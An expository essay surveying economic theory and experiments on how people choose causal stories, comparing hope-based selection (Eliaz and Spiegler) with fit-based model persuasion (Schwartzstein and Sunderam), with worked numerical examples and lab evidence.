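The hawks and the doves could each find out that they are wrong by reading the other's statistics. If the doves were right, policy would affect the regime only through nationalism, so it would make no difference among months when nationalism is weak. But the hawks' figures show that in those months the regime fell every time under a hawkish policy and half the time under a dovish one. The hawks assume that nationalism doesn't depend on policy, but the doves' figures show strong nationalism in half of the hawkish months and in none of the dovish ones.

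In the model nobody notices, because people look only at the statistics that go with the story they are considering. Someone who did notice, Eliaz and Spiegler suggest, might become suspicious of all such stories and look for a better method. Here it would be enough to compare how often the regime fell under each policy. Or she could decide that all stories are wrong anyway and keep the one that makes her feel better. Eliaz and Spiegler find this reaction equally natural, especially in politics.

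She may not get the chance to notice if the two camps use different variables, as the protectionists and free traders do, because then neither camp's figures contradict the other's story.

### When is it cheap to be wrong?

All of this assumes that people choose beliefs because they enjoy holding them. Eliaz and Spiegler defend the assumption by pointing out that one citizen has hardly any influence over public policy, so a mistaken view of it does her almost no harm. Suppose her vote has a one in a million chance of being decisive and the wrong policy would cost her $1,000. Her mistake then costs her a tenth of a cent on average, and a little hope about the future is probably worth more to her than that.

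The defense works for voters with opinions about sanctions. It fails for people who act on their own beliefs and bear the results, such as the dieter, and for a minister or small committee with real power over the policy. In *Competing Narratives in Action*, Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial study the stories people adopt about preventive health behavior, and explain their data with a model in which people believe what they want to believe. They conclude that adopting wrong stories raises infection rates. If they are right, people can be hopeful even when it is dangerous, so the low stakes of a mistake cannot fully explain why people choose hopeful stories.

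The argument also has a gap in the case where it applies best. If citizens lose nothing by being wrong, they can believe whatever they like, and they might prefer a frightening story, one that makes their opponents look wicked, or the one their friends believe. The lack of consequences explains why people don't insist on the truth, but the assumption that they want hope instead needs separate evidence.

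The defense also works better if the model describes opinion swinging over time than if it describes two camps that exist at once. When opinion swings, the dominant policy is the one in force, so its supporters can look forward to its results. With two camps, a citizen with no influence should expect whatever policy the country has, which may not be the one she favors. It's less clear why she would take pleasure in the results of a policy she doesn't expect.

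### Blaming whoever is out of power

Everyone in the 2020 model belongs to the same public, so the stories can't be about particular groups. Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2025), in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, add social groups with different attitudes to policy. Each competing platform consists of a policy, a coalition of groups and a story about what causes a good outcome, such as falling inequality. The outcome actually depends only on the policy. A good policy brings the good outcome with probability q, and a bad policy never does.

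Each group in a platform's coalition adds support equal to how likely the platform's story makes a good outcome seem, multiplied by how much the group likes the policy for its own sake. The platform's total support is the sum of these amounts. In equilibrium, only the platforms with the most support prevail.

If people knew that policy caused the outcome, nobody would support a bad policy, since it offers no chance of a good outcome. Two kinds of false story can win support for it. A denial narrative attributes the outcome to outside forces, so its believers expect the average past result whatever the government does. A tribal narrative attributes good outcomes to the absence of some group from power.

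This made-up case shows how both work. One party favors a wealth tax, the good policy, and can mobilize one million people if they are sure of the outcome. A second party opposes the tax and could mobilize three million. If the tax is in force a third of the time, a denial narrative makes falling inequality seem a third as likely as it would be under the tax. Three million people at a third of the strength count as much as one million at full strength, so the two platforms tie. If the tax were more common, the average past result would improve, and the tax's opponents would gain support from results the tax had produced.

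Suppose the opponents are instead split into three parties of one million each. Any two of them can form a coalition and tell people that inequality falls when the third party is out of power. In equilibrium, the tax is in force a quarter of the time, and each of the three possible coalitions also governs a quarter of the time. So when a given anti-tax party is out of power, the government is equally likely to be the pro-tax party or the other two anti-tax parties. The coalition's story therefore makes falling inequality seem half as likely as it is under the tax, and two million people at half strength again match one million at full strength.

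A coalition of all three opponents would be larger, but its story would be less convincing because a denial narrative would now offer only a quarter of the tax's effect. Two of the parties can make their story more convincing by leaving out the third, even though it agrees with them. The tax is now in place a quarter of the time instead of a third, though nobody's view of it has changed. Eliaz and colleagues show more generally that as political representation becomes more fragmented, false stories multiply and can crowd out the true one.

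People in this model can mobilize only for a policy, so the paper leaves out protest by people who oppose a policy but support no alternative. This seems a serious omission for a theory of scapegoating, since much real blame comes from people who are angry but have no particular plan.

### News that comes with a story

When people choose the most hopeful story, news companies also have a reason to supply stories. *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) models a news outlet that sends reports about the state of the world and tells its audience what causes success. To keep people's attention, the outlet maximizes their anticipatory utility.

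If the outlet could choose its reports but not the story that goes with them, it would report the whole truth. People with a correct model have expectations that are right on average, so their expectations rise only if their actual results improve, and accurate information gives the best results. The outlet gains from slanted reporting only if it also supplies a false story.

A person can choose among four stories about what outcomes depend on: both her actions and the state of the world, her actions alone, the state alone, or neither. The first story is true. Eliaz and Spiegler call the actions-only story "empowering". They prove that only this story can give people more anticipatory utility than the truth does, as long as the cost of an action depends on nothing but the action itself.

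The main example is an entrepreneur who hopes to be the first to develop a product. Being first is easier when it isn't worth much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good and bad times are equally common, and that being first is worth 1 in good times and nothing in bad times. If she invests, she has a 40% chance of being first in good times and an 85% chance in bad times. Investing costs 0.2. If she gets accurate news and believes the true story, she invests only in good times and earns 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.10 on average.

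The outlet does best by telling her that success is up to her and by reporting half of all bad times as good. She then invests three quarters of the time. Given a good report, she correctly thinks that times are good with probability 2/3. The record shows that people who invest are first 55% of the time, and she multiplies the two:

2/3 × 0.55 − 0.2 ≈ 0.167

This averages 0.125 over all periods, more than she could expect under the true model. Her actual average is only 0.05. The 55% is accurate, but it includes many races that she wins in bad times, when winning is worthless. The false reports help keep that figure high.

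Eliaz and Spiegler show that the outlet can't improve on the truth if success is easier in the states where it is more valuable.

When the audience is varied, followers of one outlet affect what followers of another believe, because everyone's actions go into the same record. If a single platform controls all the outlets, it may give nobody any information. People with low costs hear that success is up to them and always invest, while people with high costs hear that nothing they do matters and never invest. Competition among small outlets leads to accurate reports, but false stories remain because people can still choose how to interpret those reports. Some people end up worse off than under the monopoly.

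### When confidence wins

A story may also win because its believers expect to be accurate, even if they don't expect a good outcome. Eliaz and Spiegler cite *Competing Models*, by Montiel Olea, Ortoleva, Pai and Prat, as a related theory in a very different setting. In that paper, forecasters all see the same data but use different sets of explanatory variables, and the one who expects to make the smallest errors wins.

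In ordinary regression, a forecaster who estimates the effects of m variables from n observations expects a squared error of roughly s² × (1 + m/n), where s² is the variation her variables leave unexplained and m/n is the penalty for estimating their effects. If a simple model with one variable leaves 1.2 unexplained and a fuller model with five leaves 1.0, then with ten observations the expected errors are 1.32 and 1.50, and the forecaster with the simple model is more confident. With a hundred observations they are about 1.21 and 1.05, and the forecaster with the fuller model is more confident. The two expected errors are equal at 19 observations.

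Simple models therefore tend to win when data are scarce, even if they leave out something important. In large samples, the winning model will generally include all the relevant variables, and perhaps some useless ones. More data would not correct the hawks and doves in this way, because neither camp chose its story for its accuracy.

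## Choosing the story that best fits the past

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume instead that people adopt the story that makes past events least surprising, whether or not it gives them hope. They study model persuasion, which means changing someone's belief by offering an interpretation of data she already has. An estate agent does this when buyers already know that prices in a neighbourhood are high and he tells them the schools are the reason.

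The persuader sees the data before he speaks, but he can't change or hide them. His listener starts with an interpretation called her default. She switches to his if it makes the data at least as likely as hers does, and then updates by Bayes' rule as though his interpretation were certain. An interpretation here can be any account of how likely the data were under each possibility, not just a causal graph. Many of the examples below come from the working version, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) circulated under the same title.

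### A firm with four years behind it

A firm fails in its first two years and succeeds in the next two. An investor wants to forecast year five. Before seeing the record, she thought every success rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Her default is that nothing has changed, so the same θ applies to all four years. A firm with success rate θ produces this exact record with probability θ²(1 − θ)², which averages to 1/30 under a uniform prior on θ. With that prior, the forecast is (successes + 1) / (years + 2) = 3/6, or 1/2.

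The firm's broker tells her that new management took over after year two. On his account, the firm drew a fresh success rate at that point. The averages of (1 − θ)² and θ² are both 1/3, so the record now has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Only the two good years count towards the forecast, which rises to 3/4.

Since 1/9 is more than three times 1/30, the investor adopts the broker's story, even if nothing at the firm has changed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use a similar record of two failed startups followed by three successful ones. Under the true story, the likelihood of that record is 1.7% and the forecast chance of success is 57%, compared with 8.3% and 80% under the "this time is different" story.

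### Why a story made after the fact fits too well

Suppose that the firm never changes and that each year's result is a coin toss. All 16 possible four-year records are then equally likely. In every record except four straight failures and four straight successes, a story in which the firm changed after year one, two or three fits better than the truth. In eight of the 16, a broker selling the firm's shares can find a story of change that both fits better than the truth and raises the forecast.

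This is overfitting, because the story matches accidents in the record that won't recur. The probabilities any one story gives the 16 records must add up to 1, so it can make some records more likely only by making others less likely. The broker avoids this constraint by picking his story after he sees the record. If we give each record its likelihood under whichever of the four stories fits it best (no change, or a change after year one, two or three), the 16 likelihoods add up to about 1.51.

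A fully Bayesian investor would consider all four stories before looking at the record. Suppose she knows that one firm in ten changes in this way, with each of the three dates equally likely. She then gives "new management after year two" a prior probability of 1/30. Its good fit with the record raises that to about 10%, and her forecast, averaged over all four stories, is about 54% instead of 75%. She learns nothing more when the broker names that date, because she knows he would have named whichever date suited him.

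Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener acts as if she gives equal weight to the stories she has heard and none to any others, then relies entirely on the one that best fits the past. Averaging the two stories would improve her forecast only a little, to 69%. They defend this model of the listener by arguing that most people can judge an explanation they couldn't have invented, just as an audience can judge a joke they couldn't have written. They add that even social scientists find it hard to correct for theories chosen after the results are in.

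Comparing likelihoods doesn't always favor the more complicated story. After four straight failures, the story that nothing changed has a likelihood of 1/5, while no story of change has a likelihood above 1/8. Problems arise because people can choose a story after seeing the outcomes.

For his management book *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for fifteen years after a turning point, then looked for what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the companies' thirty-year record is eight times as likely if their average return changed at the turning point as if it stayed the same. Over nearly twenty years after publication, the companies did slightly worse than the market. When those years are included, the turning-point story is 25% less likely than the story of no change. The book was still among the five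 bestselling business books in 2016–17.

### How far a story can move someone

The listener's demand for a good fit does restrain the persuader. Call the probability that a story gives to the data its fit. By Bayes' rule,

belief after / belief before = (likelihood of the data in that state) / fit

A likelihood can't exceed 1, so no story can raise the listener's belief in anything by a factor of more than 1/fit. A story that makes the past look unsurprising therefore can't change her beliefs much.

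In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, Pat thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in a fund if he is at least 50% sure that it is good. One fund has just had a year of high returns. Pat believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have such a year. His view has a fit of 0.35 and implies a 43% chance that the fund is good, so he doesn't invest.

A broker could claim that only good funds have high returns. That would make Pat certain that the fund is good, but it would also mean that only 20% of funds have high returns. He rejects the claim because it fits the past worse than his own view does. The broker's best story is that every good fund and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns. This fits the past as well as Pat's own view does, at 0.35, and makes him 57% sure that the fund is good, so he invests. If he had started out 10% sure, no story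 could have brought him above 33%.

The limit is much looser for the four-year firm because the true story fits badly. With a fit of 1/30, a persuader can multiply beliefs by up to 30. He could claim that firms with success rates above 29/30 always fail twice and then succeed twice, and that no other firm ever does. This story fits as well as the truth and gives a forecast of 98%. Few people would listen to it, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam accept that an audience open to every possible story is unrealistic. They make this assumption to find the outer limit of what persuasion could do.

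Persuaders can therefore change people's beliefs most when people find the data hard to explain. Nobody can convince drivers that a red light means go, because the usual interpretation already fits almost perfectly. Share prices are close to random, so the true story fits any particular run of them badly. A chart-reader's account of Amazon's share price in January 2019, with a floor and a ceiling chosen after the fact, fits about four times as well as a random walk.

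More data can make this worse. For ten years of results with five successes, the story that "nothing changed" has a likelihood of only 1/2,772, so the limit on persuasion rises from 30 to 2,772. The effect depends on whether the extra data are open to interpretation. A politician's long record gives supporters and opponents more events to interpret in their favor, but if a candidate is 29, no interpretation makes her eligible to be president of the United States. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough evidence with only one interpretation rules out any given false belief, while enough ambiguous evidence lets a persuader induce any belief that the clear evidence hasn't ruled out.

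### Rival persuaders

The investor already knew the truth when the broker spoke, since it was her default. An honest adviser who repeated it would change nothing, because the true story has a fit of 1/30 and the broker's has a fit of 1/9.

The adviser could do better by being less honest. Under the true story, a firm with success rate θ produces the record with probability θ²(1 − θ)². Suppose he multiplies all these probabilities by 16, the most he can without any of them exceeding 1. Bayes' rule depends only on their ratios, so the investor still ends up with the correct belief. But the fit rises from 1/30 to 16/30, and the most optimistic forecast that any rival can achieve falls from 98% to 73%. (For the paper's five startups, it falls from 99% to 76%.) To protect a true belief, the adviser has to claim that an average firm was certain to have this record, when in fact the record was mostly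 luck. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that climate scientists are at a similar disadvantage if they feel obliged to say that some variation in temperature is noise.

When rival persuaders want opposite things, the listener learns nothing. One wants her to be optimistic about the firm and the other wants her to be pessimistic. Any story that moves her beliefs in either direction must have a fit below 1, so the other persuader can reply that the record was bound to happen however good or bad the firm is. That story fits perfectly and returns her to her prior. For the five startups, the correct forecast is 57%, but the rivals leave her at 50%.

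In a trial, then, skilled lawyers on both sides would leave a jury with the verdict it would have reached without the evidence they argued over. By contrast, when lawyers choose what evidence to produce, the usual result is that competition brings all of it out. Schwartzstein and Sunderam offer the first result as a reason why public debate hardly moves opinions on subjects like climate change, even though a single canvasser can change minds in a short conversation.

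The result requires a jury that will listen to any story and hears both sides at once. In simulations where persuaders can argue only about how much of the recent past is relevant, competition moves beliefs only part of the way towards the prior. If the jury absorbs the prosecutor's account before hearing the defence, and that account becomes its new starting point, the defence may have no story good enough to undo it.

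Persuaders also do better when they can pitch to each person privately. Pat's friend Oscar is 40% sure the fund is good and thinks that 64% of funds have high returns, whether good or bad. To convince him, the broker has to concede that at least 40% of bad funds have high returns. Pat also finds that story more convincing than his own view, but it lowers his belief that the fund is good from 43% to 38%. The broker could persuade each of them separately, but no public pitch can get both to invest.

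### Stories told before the data arrive

*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that requiring persuaders to speak before the listener sees the evidence isn't enough to protect the listener if persuaders can tell more than one story. The persuader doesn't know what the listener will see, so he supplies a different story for each possibility. After seeing the evidence, the listener adopts whichever story fits it best.

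Her main example is a politician who wants voters to regard him as the rightful winner whatever the official result. Suppose a voter is 60% sure that he will get the most votes. He tells her beforehand that the count may be honest, or that it may be crooked and name the loser as the winner. If officials announce that he won, the announcement was 60% likely under the honest story and 40% likely under the crooked one, so the voter believes the count and is certain he won. If they announce that he lost, the chances are reversed, so she decides the count was crooked and is again certain he won.

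A voter who started at 40% hears the same two stories and becomes certain that he lost, whatever the announcement. Each voter updates correctly once she has picked a story, but the announcement leaves their beliefs as far apart as possible. If either voter had stuck to one story, her belief would have risen after one announcement and fallen after the other, or not moved at all.

His influence is limited here too, because a story that gives one announcement a probability of p leaves only 1 − p for the other. For voters to adopt the intended story after each announcement, the two stories' fits must add up to at least 1. A story that moves a voter from 20% to 50% can have a fit of at most 0.4, so two such stories add up to at most 0.8. He can bring her to at most 40% whichever announcement is made. But he can lead voters who start at exactly 50% to any belief after either announcement.

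Aina also shows that if the voter has her own default view, the politician can lead her to the same beliefs by speaking early as by waiting. So making persuaders speak early helps only if it also limits them to a single story.

Another possible safeguard is to test the story on later results. In Ko (2025), *Persuasion in the Long Run*, a seller announces how informative a product test is, and buyers keep comparing his account with the possibility that the test is uninformative. If they always find out how good the product was, they eventually settle on his account, which is true in this model. But buyers who stop buying no longer find out, so a run of bad luck can make them give up permanently on a truthful seller.

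### Choosing which variables to mention

The persuaders discussed so far all reinterpret a fixed set of facts. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a persuader who chooses which variables the listener thinks about. The listener can see every true correlation among the variables the persuader mentions, and she rejects any causal graph that conflicts with those correlations.

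A naive listener accepts any graph that survives this check. If two things are correlated, a speaker can tell her that either one causes the other, without mentioning anything else. A sophisticated listener is alert to reverse causality, so she accepts that X affects Y only if X affects Y in every graph that fits the correlations she sees.

Their example is a business school that wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. In the example it doesn't, and ability and social skills lead people both to take MBAs and to earn more. The employee suspects that high earners simply choose to take the degree. The school then mentions a third variable, job experience, which raises earnings but has nothing to do with who takes an MBA. But among people with the same earnings, experience and MBAs are related.

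This is the pattern a common effect produces, as with ability and wealth among admitted students. If experience raised earnings and earnings led people to take MBAs, experience and MBAs would be correlated overall, but they aren't. The only graph of the three variables that fits has both experience and the MBA causing earnings, so the sophisticated employee accepts a false conclusion.

Burkovskaya and Starkov show that a persuader often needs at most two well-chosen extra variables to convince someone of a causal link. Removing that belief is harder. If the employer tells the employee only about ability, she will see that MBAs and earnings are still correlated among equally able people, and will keep believing in the link. To change her mind, he has to mention every common cause, and there may be many.

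If Y really causes X, no selection of variables can convince a sophisticated listener that X causes Y. Some research suggests that unions form in industries that already pay well. If that fully explains the correlation between membership and wages, a union can use the correlation to recruit naive workers but not sophisticated ones. Similarly, no one could convince a sophisticated dieter that the symptom causes the disease.

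This listener is sophisticated only in a limited sense. She worries about reverse causality but considers only graphs of the variables she has heard of, so she overlooks the possibility that something unmentioned might affect both who gets an MBA and how much they earn. Anyone who has learned to ask about hidden common causes would see that the school's evidence fits that explanation equally well. The school persuades her because her set of possible graphs leaves out the true one.

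### Hope against fit

Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that the public in Eliaz and Spiegler's model favors hopeful stories instead. To show how the two rules differ, the comparison below sets the four-year firm's record beside the same record in reverse, for a shareholder who wants the firm to do well.

| Record | Story | Likelihood of the record | Forecast of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, succeed, succeed | Nothing changed | 1/30 | 1/2 |
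| Fail, fail, succeed, succeed | New management after year two | 1/9 | 3/4 |
| Succeed, succeed, fail, fail | Nothing changed | 1/30 | 1/2 |
| Succeed, succeed, fail, fail | New management after year two | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The new-management story fits the past better than "nothing changed" whether the good years or the bad years come last, but it is more hopeful only when the good years come last. A shareholder who chooses the story that fits best can therefore become pessimistic because of what was only bad luck, whereas one who chooses the more hopeful story never would.

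A persuader who profits from optimism combines the two rules by looking for the most hopeful story that fits the past at least as well as what his listener already believes. He can find one if the good years came last. If the bad years came last, none of the three possible dates for a change will help him, and a rival who profits from pessimism has the better story. The rival could not persuade someone who believes whatever is most hopeful.

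If people chose the story that best fits the past, the hawks and doves from the 2020 model would both lose their followers. In the true story, policy and the regime's fate both affect nationalism. When each camp's story uses probabilities taken from the long record, the true story makes a typical 24 months of that record about 29 times as likely as the doves' story does, and about 118 times as likely as the hawks' story does. Burkovskaya and Starkov's listeners, including the naive ones, would also reject both camps' stories, because policy and regime change are uncorrelated in the record.

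Choosing the story that best fits the past wouldn't leave the public with the truth. A commentator who studied the same 24 months could divide them at whatever date made the hawks or the doves look right, and his story might well fit the data better than the true one. The public's errors would then depend on chance patterns in the data and the interests of whoever is free to explain them, whereas a public that chooses by hope errs toward what it would like to be true.

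People can choose by fit even when a mistake would hurt them, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler's case for choosing by hope assumes that mistakes do little harm. Pat is about to invest his own money and is trying to get the answer right. He goes wrong only because he forgets that the broker saw the returns before offering a story. Fit and hope recommend different stories when the bad years come last, so records of that kind can show which rule people follow.

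## What experiments show about which stories people accept

The theory assumes that hope and fit with the data influence which stories people accept. In 2026, Ambuehl and colleagues still described the economic evidence on wrong causal models as "nascent". Most of that evidence comes from experiments, in which researchers choose the true process and so know which stories are false.

A survey supports the more basic assumption that people explain events with causal stories. During a historic surge in inflation, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 American households and 100 academic experts to explain it, and drew their answers as causal graphs. The households' graphs were less detailed than the experts', differed widely from one another, and often included politically charged causes. In further experiments, these stories affected how much inflation people expected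 and how they interpreted new information. We can't conclude that people calculate as the theory assumes, because the researchers drew the graphs and someone can blame inflation on supply chains without multiplying probabilities.

### Two advisers and eighteen charts

Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, tested whether people follow hopeful stories when they can check them. In a laboratory at the University of Zurich, 414 subjects decided how much to invest by picking one of two advisers. Each adviser had a causal graph linking the investment, the payoff and two other variables, and the experimenters fitted both graphs to the same data. Each adviser then recommended an investment and forecast what the subject would earn from following either adviser.

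Subjects could also open 18 charts, six showing how a pair of variables moved together and twelve showing the same with a third variable held fixed. Nobody told the subjects how to connect a graph to a correlation. In each of the 14 main rounds, one adviser had the true graph and the other had the same graph with two variables swapped, so neither story was simpler.

The average subject picked the right adviser in 10 of the 14 rounds, compared with 7 expected from guessing. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate from the pattern of choices that about three fifths of subjects could recognize any of the wrong graphs, about a quarter could recognize some of them, and 17.5% made no consistent use of the data. Even the best group chose wrongly in about one round in ten. Few subjects were experts in statistics; only 54% could complete the saying "Correlation does not…". Political views made no detectable difference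 to how well subjects did.

Half the subjects played for three times as much money, up to $90, and did no better. The share who could catch any wrong graph was 65% with low stakes and 57% with high stakes. The remaining mistakes seem to come from limited ability rather than a lack of effort.

No other variable affected the investment in this experiment, so the chart of investment against payoff showed the investment's effect directly. Subjects opened that chart in only 26% of cases and relied on it alone in 2%. They opened the charts relating investment to each of the other variables more often, about 42% of the time. The median subject looked at just four charts in a round, and subjects tended to pick charts on which the two advisers' graphs disagreed.

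This partly answers the objection that the dieter could compare people who take the supplement with people who don't. Most people skip that comparison, as Spiegler assumes, but many of them still recognize that the story is false by working out what else it implies and looking for a contradiction.

Some subjects rejected a graph only if it had an arrow between two variables that were uncorrelated in the data, so they would still have missed the dieter's mistake. Her chain passes this test because the supplement is correlated with the symptom and the symptom with the disease. To see the problem, she would have to compare the supplement with the disease directly, or with the symptom held fixed. The doves' chain passes too, because each of its arrows also links correlated variables. The hawks' story fails because it has an arrow from policy to the regime's fate, and the two are uncorrelated.

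Looking for contradictions can also lead people to the worse of two wrong stories. In four extra rounds, both advisers had a false graph. When one graph contradicted the data less often than the other, about 60 to 70% of subjects chose it. In one of these rounds, the best investment was about 78. The adviser whose graph had fewer contradictions recommended 8, the other recommended 36, and most subjects followed the first.

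### Hope when the data are missing

Only about 4% of the Zurich subjects ever fell back on the adviser who promised more. Another 18% chose cautiously when they couldn't tell which adviser was right, either looking for the plan that would do least badly if its adviser was wrong or picking the smaller investment.

Hope did better when Ambuehl and Thysen took away the graphs and charts and told subjects only that one of the two advisers was right. With high stakes, the advisers' forecasts were close to these, in Swiss francs:

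| | If you follow the bold adviser | If you follow the cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Bold adviser's forecast | 72 | 42 |
| Cautious adviser's forecast | 18 | 48 |

About a third of subjects followed the bold adviser. Each adviser had announced the numbers in his own row, 72 and 42 for the bold adviser and 48 and 18 for the cautious one, so the bold adviser seems better on both counts to someone who reads along the rows. But following him would give her one of the numbers in his column, 72 or 18, while following the cautious adviser would give her 48 or 42. When the experimenters presented the numbers by column, fewer than 10% followed the bold adviser.

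To test whether the rows confused people, Ambuehl and Thysen added rounds in which one choice was better in both the best case and the worst case. Almost everyone chose it when shown the columns, but about a quarter did not when shown the rows. Most of the hopeful choices therefore look like misreadings, and subjects who scored higher on a test of careful thinking made fewer of them.

This is evidence against the idea that people accept hopeful stories because they enjoy believing them, but it counts less against the prediction that people will accept such stories. Politicians and salespeople usually forecast the results of both their own plan and their rival's. If listeners can't check either story and misread the forecasts, the bolder promise will attract some of them whether or not they enjoy believing it.

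The experiment is also a hard test for the theory. Eliaz and Spiegler defended it as an account of voters, who lose almost nothing by being wrong, but the Zurich subjects lost money when they were wrong and had at most a couple of hours to enjoy feeling hopeful.

Hope had appeared to influence people more in an earlier experiment. In *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, Ambuehl and Thysen listed people who follow attractive promises as one of three main types, and they later put the share at around 15%. But subjects in that experiment never learned what they could expect from following the rival adviser, so they had little basis for caution.

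### A false story about sixteen rows

People did much worse in an experiment reported in *Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025). About 2,000 Americans took part online, and 103 students took part in a laboratory at the London School of Economics. They saw small data tables with three columns: a choice of blue or green, an outcome that was on or off, and a symbol. They then set a policy, which was the share of the time they would choose blue. A subject earned $1 if the outcome was on, minus a cost of (2/3) × (policy − ½)².

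In the main table, blue and green each led to "on" half the time, so the best policy was one half. One symbol appeared only when the choice was blue and the outcome was "on". The true graph was therefore choice → symbol ← outcome, the same structure as the dieter's supplement, symptom and disease.

After choosing a policy without help, subjects read a story framed as advice. In the chain story, which has the doves' graph, the advice was to choose blue more often because the symbol appears only with blue and the outcome is always on when the symbol appears. Someone who fits the chain to the table thinks that blue works two thirds of the time and green one third, the same numbers as in the dieter example. The other story, which Charles and Kendall call a collider, has the hawks' graph. It presented the symbol as an outside threat, and the advice was to choose green more often because blue always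 fails without the symbol. The facts in both stories were true of the table.

Blue and green worked equally often in the 16 rows, as subjects could have found by counting. Yet before reading any story, half of the online subjects leaned towards blue, a quarter leaned towards green, and only a quarter chose a policy close to one half.

The stories then moved people in the directions that the factorization formula predicts, but by less. The average policy was 18 percentage points higher after the chain story than after the collider. According to the formula, the gap should have been between 34 and 53 points. (It gives a range because the table has no rows with green and the special symbol, so a believer in the collider story has to guess what would happen.)

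Some of this movement had nothing to do with causal reasoning. When Charles and Kendall showed subjects the chain story next to a table that didn't contain its pattern, 47% of online subjects and 27% of the students still moved towards its advice. The main results were similar without these people. With everyone included, though, policies after the chain story were only 7 points higher when the pattern was real than when it wasn't. An instruction to choose blue more often, with no reason given, worked nearly as well as the full story.

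Charles and Kendall argue that the bare instruction worked because many subjects had already come up with the chain story themselves. To test this, they asked 201 new people to study the tables and write advice for later players. For the main table, 14.5% wrote the chain story and 2% wrote the collider story. When the symbol was unrelated to everything else, only 1.5% wrote a chain story. People who wrote one for the main table generally followed it, and on average they were more certain than people who gave correct advice. The researchers passed some of the advice to 401 other people, and the chain stories misled them about as much as the ones the researchers had written. The advice writers earned money when readers found their advice helpful, so they had no particular reason to deceive anyone.

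Charles and Kendall suggest that people find chains natural because they prefer explanations with a single starting cause, and because a chain lets them think about one link at a time. The Zurich results suggest another possible reason. In this table, as in the doves' record, each arrow of the chain joins two correlated variables, so a person who checks only the arrows finds nothing wrong. The collider fails this check because its arrow from choice to outcome joins two unrelated variables.

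### Why the two experiments disagree

The Zurich subjects had important advantages over Charles and Kendall's. Their charts already showed the correlations, while Charles and Kendall's subjects had to find them in rows of colors and symbols. In the main Zurich rounds, one of the two stories was also true, so subjects only had to reject the false one. Charles and Kendall's subjects had to work out the truth themselves, at least until they saw a summary of the results.

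The small stakes probably matter less. Going all the way to blue or green cost an online subject only about 17 cents on average, so subjects had little incentive to count carefully. But the London students, two thirds of them at graduate level, responded to the stories in much the same way. Ambuehl and colleagues also point out that biases in judgment generally persist at much higher stakes, though they are sometimes weaker.

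People can learn from rows of data. Ambuehl and Thysen cite an experiment by Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel in which subjects were given no false story to consider, and about three fifths of them learned the structure connecting three variables from a list of observations.

### People mix stories

Both theories of selection assume that a person adopts one story at a time. When Charles and Kendall showed people the chain and the collider together, the average policy fell between those chosen after seeing each story alone. This could happen if some people adopted the chain and others the collider, so Charles and Kendall asked the 521 subjects in one version of the experiment how likely each story was to be true. In 92% of the answers about a pair of stories, subjects gave some probability to both.

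Charles and Kendall also gave 200 Republicans and Democrats pairs of stories on ten familiar topics, including taxes, antibiotics and space exploration. In 94% of cases, people thought both stories had some truth to them. But Charles and Kendall had asked how often each story applies in the real world, and both can apply in different places. The two parties gave clearly different answers only on guns.

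The Zurich experiment couldn't have detected mixing, because subjects had to follow one adviser or the other. That restriction is realistic for a referendum but less so for someone deciding how much of her savings to invest.

Charles and Kendall's data can also be used to test whether hope affects which stories people accept. The next table shows the policy each story supports and the payoff, in dollars, that a believer expects from it. Color makes no difference in the first pair of columns, but in the second, green is better because it leads to "on" two thirds of the time, compared with one third for blue.

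| Story | Policy, color irrelevant | Expected payoff | Policy, green better | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Chain | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Collider | 0.22–0.41 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.08–0.21 | 0.42–0.56 |

When color was irrelevant, people gave weight to both the chain and the collider. If they had chosen by hope, they would have followed only the chain, which was the most hopeful story. When green was better, the truth was more hopeful than the chain, yet the chain story still led people to choose blue more often. Many chose blue more than half the time, which made good outcomes less likely.

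Part of that pull comes from a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale, since subjects chose policies too close to one half even when the table contained no misleading pattern. The chain's effect remained after Charles and Kendall accounted for this, but it disappeared when subjects also saw a summary of how often each color worked. When color was irrelevant, the same kind of summary reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

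Choosing by fit can't explain these results either. Both false stories contradict the rows, so anyone who chose strictly by fit would have dropped them after reading the true one in the summary. The subjects behaved more as if they found both stories they heard plausible and averaged them. Averaging reduces the influence of true stories as well as false ones.

### Advisers who fit the story to the record

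Fit better predicts which stories people accept when the record is short and the teller has seen it. In an experiment in *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024), an adviser and an investor both saw ten years of a company's successes and failures. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current one. The adviser sent him a story that gave a year for the change and a chance of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic, some if he became pessimistic, and some if he was accurate. The investor didn't know which incentive his adviser had.

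In an example from Barron and Fries, a company's chance of success was 66% until its chief executive changed in year six, and 50% afterwards. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic can say that the change came in year three and that the chance then rose from 33% to 72%. Moving the date gives the current chief executive credit for more of the good years. The investor doesn't care about the previous chief executive, but lowering the earlier figure makes the whole story fit the record better.

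In practice, advisers bent the forecast towards their own interests and adjusted the other two numbers to keep the fit high. Investors ended up further from the truth with these advisers than with those paid for accuracy, even when investors knew that the adviser had no information they lacked.

To test whether fit itself was persuasive, Barron and Fries varied how well the stories fit the record. Investors were more likely to believe the stories that fit better, though they sometimes chose one that fit slightly worse than its rival. When an adviser had to compete with a story that fit well, she improved the fit of her own and made a less extreme claim.

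In one task, investors compared the true process with an adviser's story and had to say which was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's story 49% of the time, about what random guessing would produce. This figure alone doesn't show that they judged the stories by how well they fit the data, but it does show that ten years of results did little to help them recognize the truth.

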